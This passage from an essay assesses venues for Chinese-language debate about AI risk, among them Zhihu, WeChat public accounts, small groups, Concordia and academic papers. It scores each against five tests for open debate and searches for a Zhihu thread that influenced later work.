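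Preprints are now less useful for getting around this. Since late 2025, arXiv, the field's main preprint site, has accepted computer science surveys and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. Under this rule, the Peking University survey could not have appeared there first.

People outside universities lose the most. The Zhihu user who argued in 2019 that capitalists would have to limit AI would have had little chance of publishing in a journal. AI translation has made it easier for such a person to write for LessWrong, but the site's rule on AI-written text may count against someone who drafts in Chinese and relies on machine translation.

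WeChat would be a poor place for a forum because account owners control the replies and group chats hide them. A separate Chinese website could have threads and permanent links, but a few volunteers would have to check identities and remove content, which Zhihu has software and staff to do. The volunteers could lose the site if they made a mistake.

### The five tests applied

"Unknown" in this table means that outsiders can't tell.

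| Space | Open entry | Answers in place | Lasting record | Building on earlier work | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhihu | Yes | Partly | Partly | No example found | No example found |
| WeChat public accounts | Yes | Weak | Partly | Little | Possible |
| Small groups | Varies | Unknown | No | Unknown | Slight |
| Private WeChat groups | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Concordia's publications | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
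| Papers and conferences | Partly | Slow | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Zhihu does best on open entry, since most of the answers in Mao and Shi-Kupfer's sample came from people with no stated credentials. It only partly meets the test for answers in place, because authors can restrict comments and the site can lock a question, as it did with the one about *AI 2027*. The record is also partial, because a deleted answer may leave no copy.

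WeChat accounts are also open to newcomers, though finding readers is harder. They are weak on answers because the owner controls the comments. Writers do use one another's work, but copying a summary doesn't improve an argument. AI Era's summary of Amodei's January essay, which AI Frontiers calls "faithful", adds nothing to the debate. Some accounts also publish original essays, such as Li Yuhua's on the motives of American AI companies. The table lists uptake as possible because policymakers may well read these accounts, though nobody seems to have traced a decision to one.

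Among the small groups, Hong Kong's advertises its events, while newcomers to those on the mainland usually need an introduction. None has published a record of its discussions of AI risk that an outsider could follow. The evidence for uptake is one participant at NYU Shanghai who was strongly considering a career in AI safety.

Concordia chooses what it publishes, so an outsider can't post an argument there. Readers can comment on its English newsletter, but few do. Its archive is public, and it updates its own work, most recently with a second version of its risk monitoring platform in July 2026. It gets a "yes" for uptake because it has briefed organisations such as Google DeepMind, but the briefings reflect Concordia's selection rather than the result of an open debate.

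Papers and conferences do best overall. Anyone can submit a paper, but reviewers decide what gets in, and they expect finished work in an academic style. Replies arrive slowly and in a different publication. Papers leave an excellent record that later authors build on, and the association that Singer and his co-authors studied shows that the scientists involved can reach the government. Academic research has these strengths in any country. As far as anyone can see from outside, Chinese researchers lack the faster, less formal place that English speakers have alongside it.

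### Looking for a counterexample

A search found no Zhihu thread or column with an original argument about alignment that its author revised after criticism or that a paper later cited. A single such thread could change this assessment.

That is weaker evidence than it may seem. External search engines and archives cover Zhihu badly, and much of the argument takes place in comments under individual answers. Zhihu shows the date of an author's last edit but not the earlier text, so readers can't easily tell a revised argument from one that was right from the start. A researcher could also take an idea from an answer without citing it, especially if the answer's author used a pen name.

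The thread on *AI 2027* comes closest on Zhihu, because some users' objections reached two of the scenario's authors, though only through LessWrong. Nobody seems to have revised an answer or the scenario as a result.

The best Chinese example is an older one from print. In 2018 Huang Tiejun replied to Zhou Zhihua on strong AI, and three years later he published the joint article on the risks of AGI. But both men were already well-known professors, so the exchange is weak evidence of whether an unknown writer would have got a reply.

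The 2021 article left room for more argument. Huang and his colleagues recommend evolutionary algorithms as a way to give an AI human values, but immediately afterwards they write that using them to recreate the human value system would be extremely difficult. They then suggest that the only way to do it is to copy a whole human brain. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, written in English years later, points out this contradiction.
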